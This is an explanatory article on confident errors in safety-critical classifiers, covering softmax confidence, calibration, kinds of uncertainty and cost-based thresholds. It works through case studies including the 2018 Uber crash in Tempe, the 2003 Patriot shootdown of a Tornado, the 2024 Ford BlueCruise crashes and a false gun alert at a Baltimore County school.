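# Confident errors in safety-critical classifiers: how ambiguous representations lead to fatal and near-miss mistakes

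## What is a confident error, and what does a classifier's confidence mean?

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes. It may label a camera image "pedestrian" or "vehicle", or a radar track "aircraft" or "missile". A classifier is safety-critical when a physical or medical action follows from its label, such as a car braking, a weapon firing or a patient going to surgery. Engineers wrote some of these programs as explicit rules, but most recent ones are neural networks, which learn to match inputs to labels from examples that people have labelled.

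A confident error is a wrong label with a high confidence score. All classifiers make mistakes, and engineers commonly plan for them by having the system slow down, call for a second reading or hand the case to a person when the score is low. A confident error doesn't trigger these safeguards because its score is high.

### From sensor to action

A sensor produces numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a camera image. A neural network passes these numbers through a series of layers, and the last layer before the output produces a much shorter list of numbers, called features. These features are the network's representation of the input, and every later step uses only them.

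Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, set out those later steps. The network stores one list of weights for each class. It multiplies the features by the weights of a class and adds up the products, which gives that class a raw score, the logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one:

softmax value of a class = e^(its logit) ÷ (sum of e^(logit) over all classes)

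Suppose that a car's camera picks up a dark shape on the road at night, and that the classifier has three classes.

| Class | Logit | e^(logit) | Softmax value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow | 4.0 | 54.60 | 0.844 |
| Plastic bag | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.114 |
| Pedestrian | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.042 |

The label is the class with the highest value, "shadow", and the confidence is that value, 0.844. Other software turns the label into an action, here driving on.

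Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding ten to all three would leave its values unchanged. The values also sum to one for every input, so all of the probability goes to the listed classes and nothing remains for "none of these".

A decision boundary is the set of points in representation space where two classes score equally and the label changes. If the logit for "pedestrian" in the example rose to 4.0, the features would lie on the boundary between "shadow" and "pedestrian", and both classes would get a probability of 0.47. Confidence therefore falls as the features approach a boundary.

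People tend to read confidence as the probability that the label is right. In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) describe confidence as an implicit "reliability claim", and give the example of a radiologist who follows up less closely after seeing 90% on a malignant lesion. This reading is right only if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the labels given with 90% confidence are correct. The softmax formula does not guarantee calibration, because it turns any three logits, however badly chosen, into three numbers that look like probabilities.

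A confident error is a wrong label whose confidence lies above the threshold at which the system acts without further checks. Whether a wrong label counts as a confident error therefore depends on the system's threshold as well as on the classifier. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) show two photographs that the image network EfficientNet got wrong, labeling one "typewriter keyboard" with 83.14% confidence and the other "stone wall" with 87.63%. Both would be confident errors in a system with an 80% threshold, while a system with a 90% threshold would send both to a person.

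Accident investigators seldom publish a classifier's scores, and a classifier made of hand-written rules may not produce any. When a system acted on a wrong label, the record usually shows that the label passed whatever check the system had, but not what score, if any, the classifier gave it.

### Three ways for an input to be ambiguous

Informed people sometimes disagree about how to classify an input. One dermatologist may call a skin lesion malignant and another may call it benign, each with good reason. Tao and colleagues argue that the correct target in such a case is the spread of expert opinion. Training data rarely keep that spread because dataset builders usually take a majority vote and store only the winning label. Tao and colleagues built a small artificial data set in which one cluster of points belongs to one class with probability 0.7 and to another with probability 0.3. After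 the vote, every point in the cluster carries the first label, so a network trained on those labels gets no information about the 30% probability of the second class.

In other cases, people agree on what is there, but the classifier has no class for it. Anyone can recognise a person pushing a bicycle, but a classifier whose only classes are "pedestrian", "cyclist" and "vehicle" must divide all the probability among those three. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle in Tempe, Arizona. Larger class lists do not remove the difficulty. Cityscapes, a widely used collection of labelled street scenes, has 19 classes, and Chan, Rottmann and colleagues (2019) note in *The Ethical Dilemma when (not) Setting up Cost-based Decision Rules* that its labelling puts bicycles in motion under "rider". That label fits poorly when someone is pushing a bicycle across the road, because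 the bicycle is in motion but has no rider.

A classifier can also create ambiguity itself, by giving nearly identical features to two inputs that people can easily tell apart. No calculation on those features can then separate the inputs. Pearce and colleagues call this feature overlap and tried to measure how much damage it does. They trained a network on one of five image collections and tested how well a score based on its softmax values separated that collection's images from those of the other four. The average result was 88.4%, on a scale where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect separation. They attributed 7.4 points of the shortfall to feature overlap and 4.2 points to images from the other collections that landed in regions of high softmax confidence away from the training data. The overlap almost disappeared in networks that had first been trained on a large, general collection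 of photographs.

That last result is encouraging, but the foreign images in these tests were unrelated to the task (handwritten digits against clothing, for example). We can infer little from it about inputs as similar as a cyclist and a person walking beside a bicycle.

### Would more data help?

The literature on uncertainty instead separates epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge and which more information would remove, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the thing itself and would remain. Hüllermeier and Waegeman contrast a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may give even odds in both cases, but a dictionary would settle the meaning of the word. For a network that reads handwritten digits, a scrawl halfway between a 1 and a 7 creates aleatoric uncertainty, and a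 photograph of a shoe creates epistemic uncertainty.

The standard measure uses entropy, which is zero for a certain outcome and one bit for a fair coin. Suppose that two models fit the training data equally well and that we do not know which is right. If both give a pedestrian a probability of 0.5, the average is 0.5 and the total uncertainty is one bit. Learning which model is right would not reduce it, so all of it is aleatoric. If one model gives 1 and the other 0, the average is again 0.5 and the total again one bit, but now learning which model is right would remove everything, so all of it is epistemic. In general:

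total uncertainty = average entropy of the individual models + the part that comes from their disagreement

A system that reports only the averaged probability shows 0.5 in both cases.

Disagreement among people over a blurred picture is mostly aleatoric, because more votes would measure the split more precisely but not end it. If the representation has lost a difference between inputs, the uncertainty is epistemic, since a better network might recover it. Uncertainty caused by a missing class fits neither category well. If the label list has no class for people pushing bicycles, labelling more pictures of them won't help annotators choose a label, but adding that class would.

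Doubt is "irreducible" only for a given set of sensors, which further blurs the distinction. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two classes that overlap on a single measured feature but separate completely once a second feature is added. Similarly, a heat sensor might settle whether a dark shape is a person when no number of ordinary camera images would.

Whether more data reduces epistemic uncertainty also depends on where the data come from. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves this with a small example that has two regions. All the training data come from region 0, where labels are fair coin flips. In region 1, every label equals a hidden bit that has no influence on region 0. A single example from region 1 would reveal the bit and therefore every label there. The uncertainty about those labels is epistemic by the standard measure, yet no amount of data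 from region 0 reduces it. Similarly, driving a test fleet only on motorways would do little to reduce a classifier's uncertainty about pedestrian crossings.

Specialists also disagree on the definitions. *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) gives the example of a learner that has narrowed its options to the two opposed models described above. Researchers who define epistemic uncertainty as disagreement between models would say the learner has the maximum possible, while those who define it by the number of models remaining would say it has close to none. The paper also cites experiments in which estimates of the two uncertainties, computed by many different methods, had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. Such estimates probably cannot show which kind of uncertainty a running system has.

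### Why the most probable label is often the wrong basis for action

In the example of the dark shape, the classifier labeled it "shadow" and the car drove on. The softmax values behind that label also included a 4.2% chance of a pedestrian, or about one in 24, which is high enough that most drivers would slow down.

Choosing the most probable label minimizes the number of mistakes, which is the right aim if all mistakes are equally bad. Chan and colleagues point out that this usual practice therefore treats overlooking a person on the road as no worse than braking for nothing, though developers rarely state that choice. The alternative is to choose the option with the lowest expected loss. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the general rule and observes that it can be best to act as if a less probable class were true. For example, a bank may be right to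 refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

For a choice between acting and not acting, the rule reduces to a threshold. Let *p* be the probability of danger, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss, and let correct decisions cost nothing. Acting is a mistake only when there is no danger, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *F*. Not acting is a mistake only when there is danger, so its expected cost is *p* × *M*. Acting is cheaper when

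(1 − *p*) × *F* < *p* × *M*

Adding *p* × *F* to both sides gives *F* < *p* × (*F* + *M*), and therefore:

**act if *p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)**

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold is one half, which for two classes means choosing the more probable label. If a miss is 999 times as bad as a false alarm, the system should act once the probability reaches the threshold of 0.001. With that weighting, and a false alarm counted as a loss of 1, braking for the dark shape has an expected loss of 0.96 and driving on has an expected loss of 42.

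The choice of penalties for different errors has large effects. Chan and colleagues took one trained network that labels every pixel of a street scene and changed only the penalties. With equal penalties, its recall for people in the street area (the share of true cases it found) was 95%, and its precision (the share of its "person" labels that were right) was 90%. Penalties that favoured people outside the car raised recall to 99.8% but cut precision to 41%. Penalties that favoured the passenger's comfort lowered recall to 70%. The researchers describe their penalty values as ad hoc, so the results show how much the choice can matter, not how any manufacturer has made it. At 41% precision, most "person" labels are false, and braking hard for nothing on a busy road is also dangerous, which is why nobody simply sets the threshold as low as possible.

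A third option is to ask a person when there is time, though a car closing in on a dark shape has no time for this. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) derives two thresholds for deciding when to ask, assuming that the probabilities are calibrated and the reviewer is always right. In its heart failure example, the program rules the condition out on its own below 0.05, declares it present at 0.8 or above, and refers everything in between to the reviewer.

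All of these thresholds assume *p* is known, but a real system can only estimate it. In *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026) apply the cost rule to kidneys from deceased donors, to decide whether to keep an organ on the standard waiting list or send it outside the normal order. With their costs, the threshold is two thirds. Because the estimate may be wrong, each of their two simple models recommends an action only when its whole 99% confidence interval lies on one side of the threshold. Together, the models made a recommendation in 93.5% of the test cases and none in the rest.

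A threshold of 0.001 leaves much less room for error than one of two thirds. If a network assigns a real pedestrian a probability of 0.0005 when 0.04 would have been justified, the car drives on despite the cost rule. The rule can improve the choice of action for a given probability, but it cannot correct the probability itself.

### The puzzle

On the account so far, ambiguity should be fairly harmless. An input that is half one thing and half another should have features near a decision boundary, so the classifier should give it low confidence, and a system with a sensible threshold would then brake or ask for help. Confidence does carry some information of this sort, since otherwise the score in the experiments on foreign images would have been close to 50%.

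Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, tested whether networks are more uncertain about images that people label differently. They trained eight networks on small photographs in ten classes, with labels from about fifty people for each test image, and on facial expressions, with up to ten labels per face. The rank correlation between the networks' uncertainty and the people's disagreement was between 0.24 and 0.55, where 1 would mean that both put the images in the same order. On 50.4% of the photographs, people disagreed but all eight networks chose the same label.

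The 50.4% figure makes the problem look worse than it is. One careless vote out of fifty is enough to make an image count as divided, and eight networks can agree on a label even if each gives it only modest confidence. The majority label may also be correct, so the figure is not an error rate. The weak correlation is harder to dismiss because it reflects how much people disagreed and how confident the networks were. We still need to explain why many inputs that people find doubtful evidently have features far from a boundary, where a wrong label gets a high score.

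## How did misclassification contribute to deaths?

A wrong label causes harm only when something acts on it. The record of the fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, is detailed enough to trace how this happened. Uber's test car gave a woman pushing a bicycle a series of wrong labels, and almost every one led to a wrong prediction of where she was going.

### The Tempe crash, label by label

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 hit a 49-year-old woman at 39 mph and killed her. She was walking a bicycle across the road at a place without a crosswalk. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car with an experimental driving system, which had been in control for 19 minutes on a test route while a human operator sat in the driver's seat.

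The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the event from data that Uber supplied. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (NTSB, 2019) explains how the system turned a detection into a predicted path.

The system combined readings from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. It tracked each object it detected and labelled it as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other", meaning unknown. It then predicted the object's path from a goal, which depended on the label, and a tracking history, which listed the places where the sensors had already detected the object. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, would normally get the goal of travelling along that lane. An object labelled "other" got no goal, and the software assumed that it would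 stay where it was. Whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using its tracking history and treated it as new.

The table follows the woman from first detection to impact. Until the last two seconds, the car was travelling at 44 or 45 mph.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None; not in the car's path | None |
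| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Stationary; not in the car's path | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary; not in the car's path | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary; not in the car's path | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
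| 1.5 | Other | Stationary; partly in the car's path | Plan to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; fully in its path | Emergency recognised, braking held back |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; fully in its path | Alert sounds, plan to slow gradually |

Until 1.5 seconds before impact, the software did not predict that she would be in the car's path. When it had just changed her label to "vehicle" or "bicycle", it had no history to use and predicted that she would stand still. Once either label had lasted a few tenths of a second, it predicted that she would travel along the neighbouring lane, parallel to the Volvo. "Bicycle" was the label nearest to the truth, since she had a bicycle with her, but cyclists usually move along a lane, and she was walking across it.

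The label "other" caused a different problem. It let the system mark an object's type as unknown, but the next step treated any such object as stationary and ignored it unless it was already directly in the car's path. The software had no cautious response to uncertainty, such as abstaining and passing the case to a fallback or a person.

Her successive positions would have shown the danger without any label. She was about 10 feet from the median kerb when first detected, and four seconds later she was partly in the car's lane. Any object that moves this way is crossing the road, whether it is a person, a bicycle or something unknown. But the software discarded her earlier positions each time it changed her label, so it lost this evidence when the labels were least reliable.

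The NTSB found that the system never classified her correctly, but it published no confidence scores, so it is unknown whether the wrong labels had high scores. The classifier may have switched labels because her features lay close to a decision boundary and every label had a low score. Or it may have been confident each time, with the label changing because its input changed as the car approached. In either case, the system predicted her path from the current label as if that label were certain. Nothing in the published account suggests that a low score would have made the car drive more cautiously.

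### What the missing crosswalk changed

According to the detailed sections of the investigation report, Uber's software could identify pedestrians anywhere, but it gave those away from a crosswalk no explicit goal. It might still predict from their measured speed that they would cross, if it kept detecting them and labelling them as pedestrians. Press accounts have often claimed instead that the software could not recognise a pedestrian outside a crosswalk. That claim has a basis in one sentence of the report, which attributes the missing "pedestrian" label to the absence of a crosswalk.

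The missing crosswalk therefore explains a gap in the path prediction but not the wrong labels. A correct, steady label might have helped in Tempe, but the NTSB did not test this separately. To explain why the system never used the label "pedestrian", the investigators noted only that identifying objects is challenging for any such system.

A new rule that pedestrians may cross anywhere would not have helped the woman, because the software had labelled her a bicycle.

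### The last 1.2 seconds

At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software placed the woman fully in the car's path, and its plan to steer around her no longer worked. This was now an emergency under Uber's rules, because avoiding a collision would take harder or more sudden braking than the system's normal limits allowed. Those limits were a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared (about 0.71 g) and an increase in deceleration of 5 metres per second squared each second.

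In an emergency, the system held back braking for one second so that it could check the hazard again or the operator could take over, but it did not alert the operator when the delay began. Uber said it had introduced the delay to keep false alarms from causing unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. After the delay, the system would brake to its limit only if that could still prevent the collision. In Tempe, braking to the limit could not prevent it, so the system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown with 0.2 seconds left before impact. The car had already lost some speed, but only because it was approaching a planned right turn.

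Removing the one-second delay, which has attracted much of the criticism, would have changed little on its own. If the car had started braking 1.2 seconds before the crash, within its own limits, its deceleration would have reached only about 6 metres per second squared by the time of impact. By rough arithmetic, it would have hit her at about 35 mph instead of 39. After the crash, Uber allowed the braking force to build up four times as fast. By the same arithmetic, braking immediately with that change would have cut the impact speed to about 23 mph. Avoiding her altogether required an earlier warning, which the wrong path predictions had prevented.

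### The operator and the company

The NTSB identified the operator's inattention, rather than the classifier, as the probable cause of the crash. Her phone distracted her throughout the trip, so she failed to watch the road and the driving system. Records showed that her account was streaming a television programme for the whole drive. She looked down towards the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down again about six seconds before impact and back at the road with one second left. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

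Uber relied on the operator to catch the software's mistakes, yet it did little to make sure operators were watching. In the autumn of 2017, it cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. A camera filmed the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had looked at this operator's videos before the crash. The company had no safety division and no manager whose only job was to assess the risks of testing. The NTSB named Uber's risk assessment, its oversight of operators and its lack of measures against operator complacency as contributing factors. It also cited Arizona's weak oversight of testing and the decision of the pedestrian, who had taken drugs, to cross where she did.

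Uber could have foreseen that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk. Its test cars had travelled the route about 50,000 times, and its operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people doing this. Uber also trained operators to look out for them.

Uber had switched off another safeguard, the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking, during self-driving because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritise between competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, and its braking system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Those simulations assumed perfect sensors, which makes the system look better. However, the British test organisation Thatcham Research repeated the situation on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the standard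 car either stopped in time or slowed down considerably.

Uber resumed testing in December 2018 with a number of changes:

- The software keeps an object's earlier positions when its label changes.
- It can give a pedestrian the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk.
- It no longer delays emergency braking, and it brakes hard even when that can only soften a collision.
- Volvo's emergency braking stays on during self-driving.
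- Two people ride in each car, and a camera system sounds a chime when the one in the driver's seat looks away for several seconds.
- The top speed in testing fell from 45 to 25 mph.

Uber also simulated the crash with its September 2018 software. The new version labelled the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before impact, predicted that she would cross and braked in time. This is encouraging, but Uber ran the simulation itself, on a case it already knew. The new version improved both the labels and the path rules, so the result does not show how much each contributed.

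### The Tornado and the Patriot battery

On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a US Army Patriot battery, a ground unit that shoots down missiles and aircraft, destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado in Kuwait. The Tornado was descending towards its base after a mission, and both the pilot and the navigator were killed. The battery's classifier had mislabelled the aircraft on the radar display as an "anti-radiation missile", a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters. The crew believed it was coming straight at them and fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

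The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) makes clear that the Patriot system wrongly classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. The system used criteria that people had programmed, rather than criteria learned from examples. It identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply to a "friend or foe" signal, which a ground unit sends and a friendly aircraft answers automatically. The Tornado met the criteria for an anti-radiation missile as it began its descent, and it did not answer the signal.

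The system mistook the Tornado, which had two people on board, for a missile because it compared only a few measurements, and the two matched on those. Feature overlap, also called a merged representation, can therefore occur outside neural networks. The ministry's summary omits the criteria, so we cannot tell whether the Tornado met them easily or only just. Rules that are either met or not met would also have hidden this difference from the crew operating the system.

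The RAF's Board of Inquiry called the criteria "very broad". They covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and the Board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. Broad criteria match more missiles but also more aircraft, and how much this matters depends on how common each is. Suppose, with invented figures, that the criteria match 99% of missiles and one friendly aircraft in a thousand. If one missile arrives for every ten friendly aircraft, 99% of the tracks labelled as missiles really are missiles. If one arrives for every ten thousand, the share falls to 9%, although the crew would see the same symbol on the screen.

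A friendly aircraft with broken identification equipment would fail to reply, just as a missile would, so the missing reply only looked like separate confirmation that the target was a missile. The Board concluded that the Tornado's identification system had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. The system had passed a ground check before the flight, but there was no firm evidence that it answered any signal during the mission. The Board also concluded that an encrypted reply would have prevented both the missile label and the launch. The Patriot battery could send encrypted signals, but it had not loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used.

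The battery's crew had about one minute to decide whether to engage. According to the Ministry of Defence, training taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and it focused on generic threats rather than on recognising false alarms. This crew's communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so they relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and lacked a full picture of the aircraft around them. Although the crew was formally in charge of the decision, they had little means of questioning the system's classification.

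If the crew in Kuwait had waited to fire, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, which could have alerted them to the error. This is hypothetical, and waiting would have been dangerous if the missile had been real. In Tempe, by contrast, the labels changed repeatedly, but the software discarded the earlier evidence each time.

The wrong label was one of several causes. The Board listed contributory factors without ranking them, and these included the missile criteria, the rules of engagement, the crew's training, the battery's isolation, the identification fault, the planning of aircraft routes, and misleading instructions for crews without working identification. The RAF commander who reviewed the findings also asked for an identification check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every type of failure.

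### Two Ford crashes in 2024

The role of misclassification is harder to establish in more recent crashes involving driver-assistance systems. Ford's BlueCruise steers and controls speed on mapped highways, allowing hands-free driving, but the driver must keep watching the road. In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-E cars using BlueCruise hit vehicles stopped in their lane at night. On 24 February, one hit a Honda in San Antonio, Texas, at almost 75 mph, killing the Honda's driver. On 3 March, another hit a Hyundai in Philadelphia at 72 mph and pushed it into a broken-down Toyota. The drivers of the Hyundai and the Toyota died. In both crashes, neither BlueCruise nor the Ford's driver braked or steered away.

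A correct label might not have prevented these crashes. According to NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), Ford designed its cruise control to ignore stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph. Sensors can mistake signs, overpasses and bridge supports for stopped vehicles, and Ford wanted to avoid sudden, unnecessary braking in fast traffic. Both cars were above that speed, so the cruise control would not have slowed down even if the software had correctly identified a stopped car.

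The remaining safeguard, automatic emergency braking, could respond to stopped vehicles at any speed, but only if a detection from the combined camera and radar data had the highest confidence level, 5 on a scale from 0 to 5.

The Philadelphia car recorded these levels during the two seconds before impact. The log begins with a moving vehicle ahead, probably another car that had just swerved around the stopped ones. From 1.6 to 0.6 seconds before impact, it lists no vehicle. The stopped Hyundai appears only at 0.4 seconds, when it was 15 metres away. It was correctly labelled "stationary", but its confidence level remained 0 until impact. Yet an image from the car's forward camera, taken one second before the crash, shows the Hyundai about 30 metres ahead.

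This is close to the opposite of a confident error. The label was correct when it finally came, but its confidence was far too low to trigger the brakes. A high threshold prevents needless braking, but here it meant that the car did not brake. By 0.4 seconds, braking could no longer have achieved much, so the late detection mattered more than the threshold. The software may have detected the Hyundai earlier and assigned it to the wrong place, but the log can't confirm this because the software tracked many objects and stored only the vehicle it placed directly ahead in the same lane. The Philadelphia record therefore shows a detection failure, but whether misclassification also occurred is unknown.

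Even less is known about the San Antonio crash. The module that should have stored the sensor data recorded nothing about the crash, perhaps because it lost power. Data from other modules show that emergency braking was switched on but the car never requested it. The NTSB listed the system's inability to detect and respond to the stopped Honda as a contributing factor, but no one can say whether the software missed the Honda, mislabelled it or detected it with too little confidence.

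Ford told investigators that it would not expect the current generation of such braking systems to be confident enough to stop for a stationary vehicle in conditions like these. In *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*, Skores quotes a company spokesperson as saying that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". This is compatible with the other findings, because Ford's cruise control is working as designed when it does not respond to a stopped car at 70 mph.

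### Wrong labels for the drivers

The clearest evidence of confident errors in the Ford crashes comes from the software that monitored the drivers. In each car, the software used a camera to track the driver's eyes, classified the driver as attentive or distracted, and rated its confidence on a five-point scale. It classified the San Antonio driver as attentive with medium to high confidence during the last five seconds before the crash, and the Philadelphia driver as attentive with high confidence. The NTSB concluded that both drivers had disengaged from driving.

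The San Antonio driver was following directions to a charging station. In those five seconds he glanced at the road several times, for a total of one second or less, and looked at the central screen for most of the rest. The software counted a driver as distracted only after five continuous seconds of looking away, and any glance at the road of at least 0.2 seconds restarted the count. It had warned him twice in the last 30 seconds, but his glances kept restarting the count.

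The Philadelphia driver faced the windshield for the whole five seconds. An image from two seconds before the crash shows her holding what looks like a phone above the steering wheel, in her line of sight to the road. The software relied on the direction of her gaze, which is nearly the same whether a driver is watching the traffic or reading a screen held in front of it. This is another merged representation, and in this case the record includes a confidence rating.

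Investigators inferred the phone use from the image and her failure to react, and they could not examine the phone. The five-point rating is not a probability, so it cannot be used to work out how often such a label should be right. The software applied its rules correctly in both cars by Ford's own definition of distraction, but its definition of "attentive" did not match what a driver needs to do to stay safe.

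As in Tempe, the official probable causes mainly concern the drivers' behaviour. NTSB attributed the San Antonio crash to distraction and overreliance on the automation. For the Philadelphia crash, it added alcohol impairment, possibly worsened by cannabis, and driving about 27 mph over the limit in a work zone, a speed Ford's system had permitted. It asked Ford to make the monitoring software detect repeated short distractions and phones in the driver's line of sight, and to require emergency braking to be on whenever BlueCruise is in use. It also asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to require manufacturers to record data on how such systems behave before a crash. Neither Ford nor NHTSA has to follow these recommendations. NHTSA's defects office has opened its own investigation, as WardsAuto reported.

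### Tesla and reduced visibility

NHTSA has also opened an engineering analysis (EA26002) of whether Tesla's driver-assistance system detects when its own visibility is poor. This kind of failure can happen without the system mislabelling any particular object. If glare or fog blinds a camera, the software may have no usable features for a pedestrian, and the car may drive on as if the road were clear. Opening an analysis means that the agency suspects a defect, not that it has found one. It is unknown whether misclassification contributed to any of the Tesla crashes under review.

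## What do the near misses show?

In a near miss, a wrong label leads to danger but not to death or serious injury. For example, on 20 October 2025, software that searches camera footage for guns flagged a 16-year-old student outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. He had a bag of crisps, not a gun. School safety staff cancelled the alert within two minutes, but armed police still came and handcuffed him.

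### Nineteen minutes at Kenwood High School

The software, made by the Virginia company Omnilert, works with a school's existing security cameras. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) describes the checks between a camera image and a police call. The software estimates how likely it is that an object is a gun, and if the estimate passes a threshold, Omnilert's staff look at the image. They forward anything that still looks suspicious to the school district's safety staff, who confirm or cancel the alert. Police are supposed to respond only if the alert is confirmed.

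The official timeline comes from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues the alert |
| 7:05 to 7:06 p.m. | The district's director of school safety, a safety manager and a police representative review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after school hours |
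| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

The student and three friends had been waiting for a ride home after football practice. In November 2026, they sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and several officials. *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) summarises their account. At least six police cars pulled up, and eight officers ran towards them, several with guns drawn. The officers made all four kneel, then handcuffed and searched them. One officer later said, "thanks for not running away, that would have been a real problem."

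No court has ruled on these claims, but CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system that mistook Doritos bag* describes body camera footage of officers approaching and searching the student.

### Was the software confident?

IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun* reports that, according to the lawsuit, the alert carried a 90% confidence rating. If so, Kenwood is one of the few incidents with a public score. Strictly speaking, it still wasn't a confident error, because a human was supposed to check the alert before police were sent, however high the score.

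It is doubtful that a score of 90% meant a nine in ten chance of a gun. Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education, which investigated the incident, found that fewer than 1% of the alerts forwarded to the district over two years required a call to the police. If those calls all involved real guns and no other alert did, calibrated scores of 90% or higher could account for at most about one in ninety forwarded alerts. So either scores as high as Kenwood's were rare, or they greatly overstated the chance of a gun. This estimate is rough because some correct detections, such as a gun carried by an on-duty officer, need no police call. The scores of the other alerts would settle the question, but they are not public.

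### What did the image look like?

Omnilert's spokesperson blamed the lighting, the colours on the bag and the way the student held it, according to The Banner's *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips*. He said the image still looks like a gun to most people, even when they know it isn't one. Police showed the image to the student, who said it looked like a bag of chips and nothing like a gun. Omnilert has not released the image, citing its privacy policy.

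The inspector general put less weight on the bag. Investigators concluded that the software had reacted to the movement, position and angle of the student's hand, The Banner reports. He was holding something that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers, near his hip or pocket. This fits the company's remark about how he held the bag and suggests that the software classified the object partly by the hand around it.

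If most people would see a gun in the image, it was ambiguous to humans too, and the 90% score didn't reflect how much they would disagree. If hardly anyone would, the software had probably given similar features to things that people can easily tell apart. Omnilert's reviewers passed the image and the principal reported it, which favours the first explanation. But a program had already flagged it as a possible gun, so their judgements weren't independent. The three people who cancelled the alert had the same prompt and still decided that there was no threat.

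The student is Black, and his family suspects racial bias. The inspector general found none, noting that the software analyzes moving objects and does not use race or gender. That does not rule out bias, because a program that never receives a person's race can still make more mistakes about one group than another. Comparing false alert rates between groups would be a better test of the software, but it would not cover the human decisions. The student's grandfather also doubts that the principal would have reported a group of white students.

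### Did the system work as designed?

Omnilert called the alert a "false positive" but said the system had responded as designed, according to Government Technology's *AI Monitoring Mistake at Baltimore Schools Sparks Controversy*. The district's superintendent agreed that the program "did what it was supposed to do" and dismissed the idea of a comprehensive evaluation. Two county councilmen wanted a review. In CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*, one asked how a bag of Doritos had led police with guns drawn to approach a child.

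After the students sued, Omnilert apologised to them and explained its approach in a statement to WMAR-2 News (*Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips*). The company said it sends anything that could be a firearm to trained people, because missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome. By the cost rule from the first section, that priority calls for a low threshold.

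The reasoning holds as long as a false alarm only takes up a minute of a reviewer's time. At Kenwood the consequences were far more serious, because people outside the review acted on the alert. The company's claim is therefore fair as a description of the detector, which is meant to over-report. It is much less convincing for the whole system of software, messages and procedures, in which a cancelled alert could still bring armed police to a school.

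### Why the cancellation didn't stop the police

Human review caught the error, but the people who acted next did not use the review's result. The alert had gone to 15 people, five in the school system and ten in the police department. The district says that administrators outside its safety office receive alerts only to keep them informed, but nothing prevented them from acting on one.

The principal opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The cancellation came in a separate text, and the inspector general found that anyone zooming in on a phone could overlook it. The principal told investigators that they had noticed the cancellation only after watching the video, trying to reach safety staff and speaking to the police, but the students' lawyer says the principal overrode it. The difference matters legally, but in both accounts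 the system let someone pass on a cancelled alert as if it were live.

Under district rules, the principal was supposed to deal directly with the central safety office. Investigators heard that administrators had received in-person training before the system went live, but could not confirm this because the district produced no attendance records.

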